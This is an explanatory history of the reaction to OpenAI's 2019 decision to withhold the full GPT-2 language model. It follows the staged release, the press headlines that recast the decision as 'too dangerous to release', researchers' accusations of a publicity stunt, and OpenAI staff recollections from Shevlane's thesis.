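# The reaction to OpenAI withholding GPT-2 in 2019

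## What did OpenAI announce in February 2019, and what did it hold back?

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that predicts the next word of a text and can write whole passages by predicting repeatedly. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in San Francisco that began as a non-profit, announced it on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). In the post, OpenAI showed samples of the model's fluent prose and said it would not release the full model because it feared that people would misuse it. AI researchers normally expected one another to publish such programs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in a look back at 2019 that the refusal drew even more attention than the prose.

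### Language models and their weights

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, start from the standard way of writing this down. If a text $x$ consists of the pieces $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$, then

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

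The probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times the probability of "sat" after "the cat". GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 pieces (words, fragments of words and single characters) and could process up to 1,024 of them at a time. A user supplies an opening, called a prompt, and the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Radford and colleagues generated their samples by drawing at random from the 40 most likely pieces at each step.

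The probabilities come from a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, which researchers call a weight or parameter. A program sets the weights during training. The network predicts the next word of a real text, and the program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After enough text, the weights encode what the network has learned about grammar, style and the world.

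Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, explains that a researcher who releases a model uploads a file of code that defines the network's structure and a very long list of numbers, called the weights. A paper tells a competent reader how to build a similar model, but the reader must still gather the text, write or adapt the training code and pay for the computing. Downloading the weights avoids this work and expense. Shevlane roughly equates a trained model with code plus data plus compute, and estimates that the computing for a copy of the full GPT-2 would have cost 25,000 to 50,000 dollars.

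That person can also adapt the model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a narrower body of text. OpenAI said, for example, that after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write new reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. Releasing weights also can't be undone. A laboratory that withholds them can publish them later, but it can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

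### What was new about GPT-2

OpenAI described GPT-2 as "a direct scale-up of GPT", its 2018 model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters. Like its predecessor, it was a Transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Radford and colleagues reported only a few changes to the design: they moved and added some normalisation steps, changed how the weights were initialised, enlarged the vocabulary and doubled the length of text the model could consider at once.

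The training text was new, though. Earlier researchers had mostly trained language models on one kind of writing, such as news or Wikipedia. Radford and colleagues wanted variety without the gibberish that fills much of the web, so they relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to filter pages. They collected 45 million links from Reddit posts that had earned at least three "karma", the site's points for approval. After they removed duplicates and every Wikipedia page, they had slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they named WebText.

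Trained on this mixture, GPT-2 could attempt tasks it had not been specifically trained for. If a user put "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article, the model wrote something like a summary, often with muddled details. It set records on several standard tests of word prediction but trailed specialised systems at summarising and translating.

Its free writing made the stronger impression. The best-known sample begins with a two-sentence, human-written prompt about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley of the Andes. GPT-2 continued it as a news story and added a character, Dr Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz. He and his companions travel up the valley past a natural fountain, and he comments on the animals' dialect and possible Argentine origins. The story keeps the same subject, main character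 and journalistic tone for nine paragraphs, but it gives the unicorns four horns and ends with Pérez proposing a DNA test to determine whether they descend from a lost alien race.

Radford and colleagues labelled the unicorn story as the best of ten attempts, and they also printed unselected samples, including a muddled Civil War biography and several recipes for chocolate cake. OpenAI's post said that a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure ones. It repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses on the same day as the model's strengths, but a reader who saw only the unicorn story would not have known about them.

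### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. On 14 February it published the technical paper, the weights of the smallest version and the code for generating text from it. That version was about as large as the original GPT. The online repository also held raw output, with a warning that the samples were unfiltered. OpenAI used a common open-source licence and added a request that users act responsibly and label text generated by GPT-2. Shevlane doubts that anyone could have enforced the request, and knows of no attempt by OpenAI to do so.

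OpenAI withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the WebText dataset and the training code, although Shevlane notes that the repository contained some of the code needed for training. It withheld almost none of the ideas, since anyone could read in the paper how the model worked and how OpenAI had chosen the text. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that such techniques were so central to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field.

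For the larger weights, OpenAI gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as its reason and listed four misuses that it could imagine:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating abusive or faked posts for social media
- automating spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

People already did each of these things by hand. OpenAI worried that models like GPT-2, together with advances in synthetic images, audio and video, were making fake content cheaper to produce. The post also lists benign uses, including writing assistants, better dialogue programs and speech recognition. The word "dangerous" does not appear in OpenAI's explanation of its decision.

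OpenAI called the decision an "experiment" several times in the post. It first described the release of the small model as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, where a person who discovers a flaw in a product tells the vendor privately and waits a limited time before publishing. The parallel was loose, because a vendor uses the delay to repair the flaw and nobody could repair GPT-2's fluency. OpenAI hoped to gain time for discussion. It admitted that other researchers could rebuild the model and publish the result, and claimed only that its approach would limit how many organisations could do so at first.

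The company was openly unsure of itself. It wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", but that AI researchers would eventually have to settle their publication norms, the shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom. It pointed to biotechnology and computer security as fields that had long argued over the same question, and it offered GPT-2 as a case study. (In April 2026 its chief executive, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the nervousness over GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", though one that had taught the company to release its systems step by step.)

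OpenAI had thus argued both that people might do harm with this particular model and that the field needed practice in withholding models before it built one that had to be withheld. These reasons were independent. A reader could think GPT-2 harmless and still welcome the practice, or could take the risk of fake news seriously and think that a delay of some months would achieve nothing. Much of the quarrel that followed came from people responding to different reasons.

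OpenAI promised to "further publicly discuss this strategy in six months" but did not promise to release anything. In February, nobody outside the company had grounds to assume that it would ever release the full model.

### The custom it broke, and two warnings

By 2019, AI researchers expected one another to put their software online. Shevlane describes how they wrote up an experiment for one of the big conferences and uploaded the code to GitHub, a website for sharing software. Reviewers looked favorably on papers that linked to their code. If a model took weeks or thousands of dollars to train, researchers generally expected one another to share the trained model too, so that others could check that it performed as described and build on it without training it again.

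Large companies did not always follow the custom of sharing research. Google and Facebook trained models on in-house datasets that they never shared. But OpenAI had released the original GPT in 2018, and Google had released BERT, a comparable language model, later that year, so OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in February 2019 stood out. Its reason was also unusual, because AI researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property or to stop a rival from publishing first.

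That last observation comes from Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 authors that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. It appeared a year before GPT-2, and three of its authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, also signed the GPT-2 post. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned that people could use synthetic text to impersonate others online or sway public opinion. It found that norms in machine learning "strongly point towards openness", described the benefits of openness, and asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication of a finding for security reasons.

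Brundage and colleagues left the question open and proposed several arrangements for study. Researchers in sensitive areas might assess the risks of a result before publishing it, and might share some results only with trusted organisations. A central provider might also let customers use a system without giving them its technical details, which is roughly how OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in 2020.

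The report also contains two cautions that critics could have applied to OpenAI's decision. The first was that limiting the spread of an AI advance would probably be difficult, since other people reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. The second was that misuse should not become an excuse for more secrecy than necessary, for instance when the real motive was commercial competition. The report said that anyone who departed from openness should give reasons in public so that others could judge them. OpenAI gave its reasons publicly in February 2019.

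The other forerunner was OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, ten months before the GPT-2 announcement. In it, OpenAI said that it then published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was arguing this publicly at the time. OpenAI quoted the sentence in the GPT-2 post and presented its decision to withhold as perhaps the first instance of what it had predicted.

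### The four releases

OpenAI released the full model nine months later, in November 2019. In a May update to the original post, it called its approach "staged release". It would publish larger versions one after another and use the time between them to study how people used the smaller ones. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with selected partners. The six-month discussion followed in August, when OpenAI released the third version along with a report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). By November, other organisations had published larger models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release to learn from.

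Accounts of the episode give different sizes for the same models because OpenAI first published parameter counts that it later said "were wrong due to an error". The small model is listed at 117 million parameters in early texts and 124 million in later ones.

| 2019 | Version released | Parameters as first stated | Parameters as corrected | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Small | 117 million | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text, raw samples |
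| May | Medium | 345 million | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of WebText, a first tool for detecting GPT-2's text |
| August | Large | 762 million | 774 million | Report on the release, model legal agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | Full | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | Updated report, improved detection tool |

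## How did the story become an AI "too dangerous to release"?

Reporters learned about GPT-2 before most AI researchers did. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, OpenAI emailed selected journalists who had agreed to an embargo, a promise not to publish before a set time. The email described the model and included a statement by OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, explaining the decision to withhold it. The same statement also went into the blog post. Embargoes are common in technology journalism because they give reporters time to read a paper and talk to people about it. They also cause many stories to appear at once, as happened on 14 February 2019.

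Some of the journalists could also try the model. In *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, Vincent (2019) reported that OpenAI had given several publications, including The Verge, temporary access. Will Knight mentioned a similar arrangement in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), and VentureBeat also said that OpenAI had let it generate text. Shevlane writes that OpenAI briefed "a handful" of journalists. Those with access could go beyond the samples OpenAI had picked. For instance, when Vincent typed in an antisemitic claim about the media, GPT-2 continued it as a conspiracy theory that included a book it attributed to Joseph Goebbels.

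OpenAI staff had reasons to want a wide audience. Shevlane interviewed several of them under pseudonyms, and a senior one recalled a blog post that Google researchers had published in January 2019 about Transformer-XL, a related type of neural network. The Google researchers listed the writing of realistic, long articles among its exciting uses. OpenAI staff concluded that others were about to start discussing machine-written text, that Google would not make an issue of how it released such a model, and that OpenAI should "try and frame this" first. A member of the policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers were a key part of settling what to publish, but were perhaps not the people who had to solve the wider problem of misuse. If governments and the public had to prepare, somebody had to tell them, and newspapers were an obvious way to do it. (Critics suspected a simpler motive, publicity.)

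### What the first reporters wrote

The reporters who had tried the model mostly wrote careful articles under more dramatic headlines. Vincent's headline ended with the word "slanders", but he wrote that GPT-2's prose was usually easy to identify as machine-written because it tended to stray off topic and lacked overall coherence. He was impressed that a program trained only to predict words could attempt so many tasks.

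The reporter began with an essay the model had written on why recycling is bad for the world. David Luan, OpenAI's vice-president of engineering, told him that a student could have submitted it for the SAT, an American college entrance test, and got a good score. Dario Amodei, the research director, added that the model wrote this well only "a small fraction of the time", and that it was nowhere near as good at translation as specialised systems. OpenAI therefore told at least one reporter about the model's flaws before publication, and he printed them, which is relevant to the later argument over who misled whom.

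Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, praised The Verge's coverage the next day as thoughtful and thorough (Howard, 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*). He was not a neutral judge, since The Verge had interviewed him for the story. But he also reported that academics in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, thought the press should not have covered GPT-2 at all because it was nothing special.

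At MIT Technology Review, the gap between headline and article was wider. Under a headline about convincing prose and mass-produced fake news, Knight opened with an invented report that Russia had declared war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally fired a missile. Much further down, he wrote that GPT-2 often produced "superficially coherent gibberish" or text that seemed to be copied from news sites. He also quoted Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, who admired the research but was less worried about fake news because people could easily write it themselves. The article's web address mentions fake news, bogus tweets "and plenty of gibberish", so someone at the magazine had evidently considered a more balanced title.

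At least one outlet with early access to GPT-2 ran a plain headline. Judging by the article's web address, VentureBeat's headline mentioned only that the outlet had generated text with a model that performed very well on several language tasks.

OpenAI's staff still made alarming statements. Clark told Vincent that somebody would eventually use synthetic video, images, audio or text to "break an information state", and would poison online discussion by filling it with coherent nonsense. He told Knight that OpenAI had quickly found it easy to generate "malicious-esque" content. Luan said the next step was to give GPT-2 more data, and that the team was interested and "maybe a little scared" to see what would happen.

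Several outlets also used the phrase "deepfakes for text", a reference to doctored videos that put one person's face on another's body. Cockburn, a reporter at the Independent, wrote that the software had been "dubbed" this because of its success, but didn't say by whom. Shevlane's interviews show that OpenAI staff had used almost the same words about the model in 2018, and the blog post also made the comparison, though less bluntly.

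Most of these warnings concerned later systems. Clark said that language models were less mature than deepfakes but could be used for disinformation "if" they matured, which he thought might take one or two years. He thought it might be safer to discuss such dangers before they arrived. A long article could distinguish GPT-2 from its successors, but a headline had room for only one model, so the warnings became attached to GPT-2, which already existed.

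### How "malicious" became "too dangerous"

OpenAI's announcement mentioned "malicious applications" but did not use the phrase "too dangerous", and neither Vincent nor Knight quoted its staff using it. The phrase still dates back at least to the day of the announcement, when Hern (2019) reported the decision in the Guardian under the headline *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators*.

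Alex Hern's article gave a milder account of OpenAI's reasoning than its headline did. In a passage that appears in The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?*, he wrote that OpenAI was departing from its normal practice to allow more time "to discuss the ramifications". A laboratory may well want that discussion because it is frightened, but asking for time is not the same as declaring a program unfit for release. The web address of the Guardian's page, like that of Knight's story, is also milder than the headline. It describes an AI backed by Elon Musk that writes convincing news fiction. At most newspapers an editor, not the reporter, writes the headline, so Hern may not have chosen the phrase.

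The headline included the word "may", but the Independent dropped it a day later. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) repeated the claim in its first sentence, again attributing it to the software's creators. All the statements it then quoted from OpenAI came from the blog post, and none includes the word "dangerous". Its second sentence gave a milder concern that OpenAI had expressed, that people could misuse the model. The article also reported how often the model's attempts failed. Anyone who read to the end would have understood GPT-2 fairly well but wrongly believed that OpenAI had called it too dangerous to release.

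Also on 15 February, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, put the phrase in quotation marks in its headline *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019). The wording is so close to the Guardian's that Nieman Lab was probably quoting the newspaper, but a reader who saw only the headline would have taken the Guardian's paraphrase for OpenAI's own words.

OpenAI had used the word "malicious" to describe what people might do with its technology. The BBC's headline, *Researchers create 'malicious' writing AI*, applied the word to the program itself, although the article's first sentence explained OpenAI's meaning correctly (Lee, 2019). Lee was otherwise sceptical, and remarked that OpenAI's worry about fake news was also an admission that its system's output was unreliable. A website for information professionals reposted his article under a new title,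 "This AI Fake Text May Be Too Dangerous".

Other outlets worked from the early stories. TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* relied partly on the Guardian, and its first sentence made a weaker claim than its headline, saying that OpenAI had held the system back because it "could be dangerous in the wrong hands". The article also wrongly described the varied web pages in the training data as news articles, and it credited the Guardian with reporting that GPT-2 often translated and summarised better than systems built for those jobs, the reverse of what OpenAI had found. But it quoted Clark's explanation that OpenAI had to experiment to learn what its models could do, and that many people outside the company were better at imagining malicious uses. Clark was describing ignorance about a risk, which is hard to reconcile with the headline's "deemed too dangerous".

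Colgrass (2019) combined material from the Guardian and The Verge in *This Technology Is Too Good —and Scary—to Be Released*, published by the news digest Newser on 16 February. He wrote that the makers were keeping the system hidden "for our own protection", and repeated the antisemitic passage from Vincent's test. The start-up news site TechCrunch published its story on 17 February, and Bailey reposted its headline, *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It's Considered too Dangerous*, on a blog about digital scholarship. The headline doesn't identify who considered the generator dangerous.

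Two later versions used almost the same sentence. ScienceAlert, a popular science site, wrote that a group of computer scientists had developed an advanced AI "they say is too dangerous to release to the public"; the text survives in a Lifeboat Foundation repost of 19 February, *Scientists Developed an AI So Advanced They Say It's Too Dangerous* (2019). In Forbes, Martin's *New AI Development So Advanced It's Too Dangerous To Release, Says Scientists* also described a group of scientists "developing an advanced AI they say is too dangerous to be released". One writer probably adapted the other's sentence, or both adapted a third. ScienceAlert quoted OpenAI's actual reason in its next paragraph. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called this headline "overwrought", although she found the model's text astoundingly humanlike.

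Elon Musk's fame helped the story spread. The Guardian put his name in its article's web address, and the Independent, the BBC, TechRadar, The Week, ScienceAlert and Forbes mentioned him, usually in the first sentence or two, although The Next Web pointed out that he was no longer involved with OpenAI.

Not every outlet that arrived late made the story more frightening. On 18 February Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, ran a sober report by Walker (2019), in *AI research firm holds back on release of text generator*, which gave fear of fake news as the reason and mentioned the smaller model and the technical paper straight away. Four days later, in the online magazine Slate, Mak (2019), in *When Is Technology Too Dangerous to Release to the Public?*, used the phrase for a general question about publishing technology. (In April 2026 a user of a link-sharing site, surprisetalk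 (2026), in *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*, circulated Mak's article under a title that attributes the verdict to OpenAI.)

"Too dangerous to release" is a crude but recognisable summary of a laboratory's decision to withhold a program because it fears what people will do with it. The added words "say creators" are more misleading. The headlines presented an openly uncertain experiment as a finding by experts about a particular machine, and most of them left out the smaller version that OpenAI had released.

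### Complaints about how OpenAI handled the press

Some AI researchers objected that OpenAI had gone to journalists first. Matt Gardner, an NLP researcher, complained on Twitter on 19 February, in a post that The Next Web reproduced, that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. He concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. Shevlane collected similar reactions from unnamed researchers. One accused OpenAI of using the media to promote its model while giving access "to only journalists", although many others were working on the same topic. Another wrote that reporters can't resist a story about scary AI, that this one had been spoon-fed to them, and that OpenAI should have started the conversation in academic circles. A third agreed with withholding the model but thought OpenAI had explained it in the wrong way and to the wrong audience.

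The complaint about access is largely right. Vincent, Knight and VentureBeat disclosed that they had used the model, and OpenAI did not begin sharing the larger versions with outside research partners until May. But OpenAI's blog post did thank several outsiders for comments on drafts, including Sam Bowman, an NLP researcher at New York University, and the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Rebecca Crootof. Reading a draft is much less than testing a model, and the acknowledgement doesn't indicate that any of them had tested it. The order of events is not enough evidence for Gardner's conclusion about OpenAI's intentions.

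The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, directly linked headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", from a Guardian column, to OpenAI's decision to give a small number of journalists the full model before publication. EFF thought OpenAI could have shared the model with the public, or at least arranged a discussion between journalists and other experts. It wanted people to learn what such systems could do rather than hear vague talk of existential threats.

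This is partly right. A reporter who spends a short time with one language model cannot easily tell how far it surpasses the others, and a researcher who has used several could have helped. But access alone does not explain the worst headlines. Vincent and Knight had used GPT-2, consulted outside researchers and described its failures at length, while several of the writers who called it too dangerous were summarising other people's articles.

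Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, put more weight on OpenAI's own presentation. In a post reproduced by Zeus News, he wrote that OpenAI had trained a language model on a lot of data, shown that it was useful for other tasks, and announced it with a "puffy press release" that included an animation of dancing text. "The world promptly lost its mind," he wrote, and then explained how a language model calculates probabilities. The joke contrasts a familiar technique with the response to it. The "press release" was in fact a blog post with a technical paper attached, but it served the same purpose, and OpenAI had chosen which samples to show.

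Some researchers worried more about their field's reputation than about GPT-2. In a follow-up for The Verge later that month, Vincent (2019) reported that many of them accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and inadvertently stoking "mass hysteria" about AI. Shevlane compares the public's view of AI to a shared resource that critics thought OpenAI had polluted. If AI falls short of inflated expectations, the whole field may lose funding, as it did in earlier slumps that researchers call "AI winters". One researcher likened every overstatement of AI's abilities to credit card debt that the industry would have to repay.

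Shevlane also notes that AI researchers readily tell the public to distrust current systems because they fail in unexpected ways, but warning that progress itself is a source of risk is much more controversial among them. OpenAI broke with both this custom and the custom of sharing models, which probably caused some of the anger. The anger may still have been justified, since the headlines had misreported what OpenAI said.

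The Next Web blamed both journalists and OpenAI. It found most of the reporting "quite deep" but the headlines shallow, and it faulted journalists for letting others use them as a mouthpiece. Its main criticism of OpenAI was about the embargoed email. About half of the email dealt with GPT-2 and half with the ethics of releasing AI models in general. The Next Web argued that these were separate stories and that OpenAI had manipulated the press by sending them together, whether or not it meant to. It feared that the result would damage research, discredit the media and distort politicians' views of AI.

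OpenAI's representatives told The Next Web that they had not wanted journalists to think the company was withholding GPT-2 because it knew the model was dangerous. They said the company wasn't certain that the model was safe, and that they were more concerned about AI text generators in general than about GPT-2 in particular. On *This Week in Machine Learning*, a programme presented by Sam Charrington, they also defended the release as an experiment before a panel that included critics of the decision.

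The reply is consistent with what OpenAI published on 14 February, so the company did not invent it afterwards. Clark had also told Knight before publication that the technology still needed to mature. But the reply is weaker as a defence of the company's communications. A reader who hears that a laboratory is withholding a text generator because it is worried about text generators will naturally assume that the worry is about that one. Clark linked the two in a sentence that appeared in both the email and the post, giving "concerns about large language models being used to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language" as the reason OpenAI was releasing only a much smaller version of GPT-2.

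## Was it a publicity stunt?

Some critics suspected OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 to get press coverage. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the neural network library Keras, called the partial release a publicity stunt and an irresponsible, fear-mongering PR tactic. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), published six days after the announcement, described "massive blowback" from AI researchers and listed the accusation of a "media stunt" first among their complaints.

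### The accusers

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, led the more serious criticism. In a tweet responding to the announcement, she called the decision "Malicious BS", reusing OpenAI's own adjective. In a blog post, she argued that the company was using its clout to "make ML research more closed and inaccessible". Vincent, who reported both remarks, noted that she was speaking for herself, not for Nvidia.

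Zachary Lipton described her Twitter exchange with Jack Clark in the post that Zeus News reproduced. She accused OpenAI of using claims that the model was "too dangerous to release" as clickbait. OpenAI hadn't used that phrase, so part of her complaint was about the headlines. Clark answered that the company was worried about people using the technology to impersonate others or fabricate news.

When Vincent interviewed her later that month, Anandkumar was kinder about OpenAI's staff, saying she had "deep admiration" for them and found the work interesting. But she was just as firm that it didn't deserve this sort of media attention, which she said was unhealthy for both researchers and the public. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* paraphrased her as being more worried about fake news about AI than fake news written by AI.

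Lipton's own argument was that OpenAI had a history of using its blog and its fame to publicize immature work, often by playing up the safety side of research that wasn't yet intellectually solid. His one example was an earlier OpenAI result, covered in the New York Times, showing that a program that learns by trial and error will learn unwanted behaviour if its designers give it the wrong goal. Lipton thought this unsurprising, and most specialists probably agreed, but a single example is weak evidence of a pattern.

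He didn't rule out that OpenAI was sincere, either. Its staff often spoke of AI falling into the wrong hands, he wrote, and the fake articles might have worried them. He was harsher in the comments under his post, where he told a reader that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for starting a serious discussion of misuse, an objection that would hold even if OpenAI was sincere.

Soumith Chintala, the creator of PyTorch, another popular neural network library, liked Lipton's post and offered a milder version of it. He tweeted that the press rollout had failed to separate an invitation to discuss increasingly powerful language models from a boast about a "super-powerful world-overtaking model" (reproduced in *Examining the Transformer Architecture*, Agarwal, 2019).

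Several of the accusers had interests of their own. Google and Facebook ran laboratories that competed with OpenAI for staff and attention, and Nvidia sold the chips that much of the field used to train its models. That doesn't make the accusers wrong, and Lipton, an academic, made much the same accusation.

### The jokes

Much of the criticism was mockery. Vincent reported that researchers had turned the affair into a meme, joking that they had made an amazing breakthrough in their own lab that was unfortunately too dangerous to share. Lipton mentioned "comedic jabs" from Yoav Goldberg, an NLP researcher, and Ben Recht, who works on machine learning at Berkeley. On 19 February Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, tweeted that every new human could generate fake news and spread conspiracy theories, and asked, "Should we stop making babies then?" He explicitly marked the tweet as trolling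 and joking.

LeCun's joke implies that the mere possibility of misuse can't justify holding something back, because almost anything can be misused. But OpenAI had made a narrower claim, that software would let people produce fake text cheaply and in bulk. Babies are a poor comparison because they need many years of upbringing before they can write any.

Critics mocked OpenAI's name. On the day of the announcement, a Twitter user told Clark that the company might as well call itself "AIGatekeeper", and others preferred "ClosedAI". VentureBeat reported the more serious complaint that it was terribly ironic for a non-profit named OpenAI to begin closing off its work.

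### Coverage, exaggeration and motive

The word "stunt" combines three accusations: that OpenAI sought coverage, that it exaggerated the danger, and that it withheld the model to get coverage. Each needs different evidence, because a laboratory can seek coverage, and even overstate a risk, without choosing its release policy for publicity.

OpenAI clearly sought coverage. It briefed reporters under embargo and let some of them use the model before most researchers had heard of it. Lipton suspected from the timing of the big stories that OpenAI had orchestrated the rollout, and the embargo supports his suspicion. But he also named DeepMind and Facebook as frequent sources of overhyped AI news, so OpenAI's fault here was quite ordinary.

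One of Lipton's readers, who directed a centre for health communication at Northwestern University, thought the story was newsworthy. He had published papers on machine learning in the 1980s, yet had no idea that programs could now write long, coherent passages. He suggested that specialists might have lost perspective on how far the technology had come in five years. Lipton agreed that the public should know about such advances, but he objected to people learning about them from a splashy press release that mixed a model with a poorly explained policy agenda.

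Whether OpenAI exaggerated depends partly on how dangerous GPT-2 was, which later evidence can help settle, but one can already compare the company's February claims with the support it offered for them. Its announcement was full of hedges, and Miles Brundage, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the social effects of AI, asked Vincent's readers "to distinguish what we said from what others said". He came close to conceding Chintala's point when he wrote that OpenAI had wanted to describe both GPT-2's present abilities and the risks of a broader class of systems, and "should have been more precise on that distinction".

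Brundage also said that OpenAI had told journalists the model sometimes broke, and had hoped they would see this when they tried it. He said they did, though perhaps less than OpenAI had imagined.

OpenAI offered little evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. EFF complained that the company had published a bulleted list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment. Delip Rao, an expert on text generation who had worked on detecting fake news, told Vincent that OpenAI had not "spent enough time proving it was actually dangerous". Brundage replied that the company had consulted outside experts, but it had not published a study that a sceptic could check.

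Someone inside the company seems to have shared this concern. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that in April 2019, two months after the announcement, a colleague on the policy team "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out how little research they had to guide good decisions about the larger models. OpenAI's claims were milder than the headlines, but it asked people to take seriously a risk that it had barely begun to study. Whether that was exaggeration or caution depends on how much evidence a laboratory should have before it withholds a model.

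The accusation that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity is the most serious and the hardest to test. Withholding the model did bring coverage. Mitchell writes that it got people's attention, and that GPT-2 was the biggest news in AI for several weeks. The Next Web observed that the story immediately became about the decision, and that few outlets covered the research straightforwardly. But this doesn't show that OpenAI acted to get coverage, since people often foresee, and even welcome, effects that were not their reason for acting.

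OpenAI also had other ways to attract attention. The New York Times had covered the lab's earlier work, as Lipton complained. In October 2019, OpenAI announced a harmless feat, a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. In *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube*, Boykis (2019) recalls retweeting the news after a "two-second glance". Withholding GPT-2 probably made a big story bigger, but OpenAI could get coverage without withholding a model.

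### What OpenAI's staff remembered

Shevlane's thesis gives the best available account of how OpenAI reached its decision. He conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and he gave most interviewees pseudonyms. The senior member of OpenAI who recalled the April warning appears as Cameron.

Cameron said that OpenAI's release decisions generally began with many staff playing with whatever it had built, which in 2018 included early versions of GPT-2. Staff asked one another whether "deep fakes for text" were worth worrying about, and Cameron remembered most people, himself included, being confused. They grew more worried when they saw samples. Some told him, "don't release this before the midterms", the US congressional elections of November 2018. Another OpenAI interviewee mentioned the misinformation that had circulated on Facebook around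 the 2016 and 2018 elections, and how easily GPT-2 wrote stories about things that had never happened.

The model improved during training. Around December or January, Cameron was generating fake news on a laptop in an airport, about Theresa May and Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good the model had become. He posted samples to colleagues on Slack and told them which attempt had produced each one, so nobody would think he had picked only the best. He thought this made people "freak out a lot more".

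If these memories are right, people at OpenAI were advising delay months before the company briefed any reporters, and for the same reason it later gave in public. Dated documents support part of the account. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and OpenAI's Charter, both from early 2018, had already raised the possibility of publishing less for security reasons. Howard pointed out at the time that the paper's lead author now worked at OpenAI and had been heavily involved in the decision to withhold GPT-2. The samples OpenAI published in February also included a story about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. None of this proves that worry was the deciding factor, but it makes it unlikely that OpenAI invented the worry for the press.

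Dario Amodei gave a version of the same reasoning in public. In a conversation reported by Axios, he told two leading AI researchers from Facebook that the designers of Twitter, Facebook and other seemingly innocuous platforms had not considered that they might be changing public discourse in a democracy, and that the world was now suffering the consequences.

Besides fear of fake news, the staff described a symbolic motive. Cameron said OpenAI had withheld the model because of potential misuse and also as "a symbolic thing". The thought was, "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" Robin, a pseudonymous member of the policy team, agreed that there was "some symbolism". Cameron expected progress to accelerate, and thought that if researchers didn't start changing their publication norms while doing so still seemed like "a big joke", they wouldn't be ready in five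 years, when it mattered. In Shevlane's summary, OpenAI needed a way to deal with GPT-2 and was also looking for a case where it could apply greater caution about releasing models.

A Google blog post in January had made OpenAI's staff feel an urgent need to frame the debate first. Cameron was sure that Google would not attempt any "crazy release philosophy" of its own. If Google had released a similar model in the usual way, withholding GPT-2 would have been pointless.

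By its own staff's account, OpenAI wanted people to notice that it was withholding GPT-2. It hoped to set an example by breaking with custom and to frame the debate before its rival did, and both aims required publicity. The recollections support the critics to that extent, but they don't support the cynical claim that the company cared about the attention and only pretended to care about the risk.

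The interviews have limits. Cameron and Robin worked for the company under suspicion. At least part of Cameron's account dates from 2020, well after the row, when he had reason to remember the decision as thoughtful. The pseudonyms protect the speakers but prevent readers from checking what they said against other sources. Shevlane writes that he didn't take everything his interviewees told him at face value. He also discloses that he joined DeepMind, a rival laboratory owned by Google's parent company, in April 2022, after finishing his draft but before his last additions.

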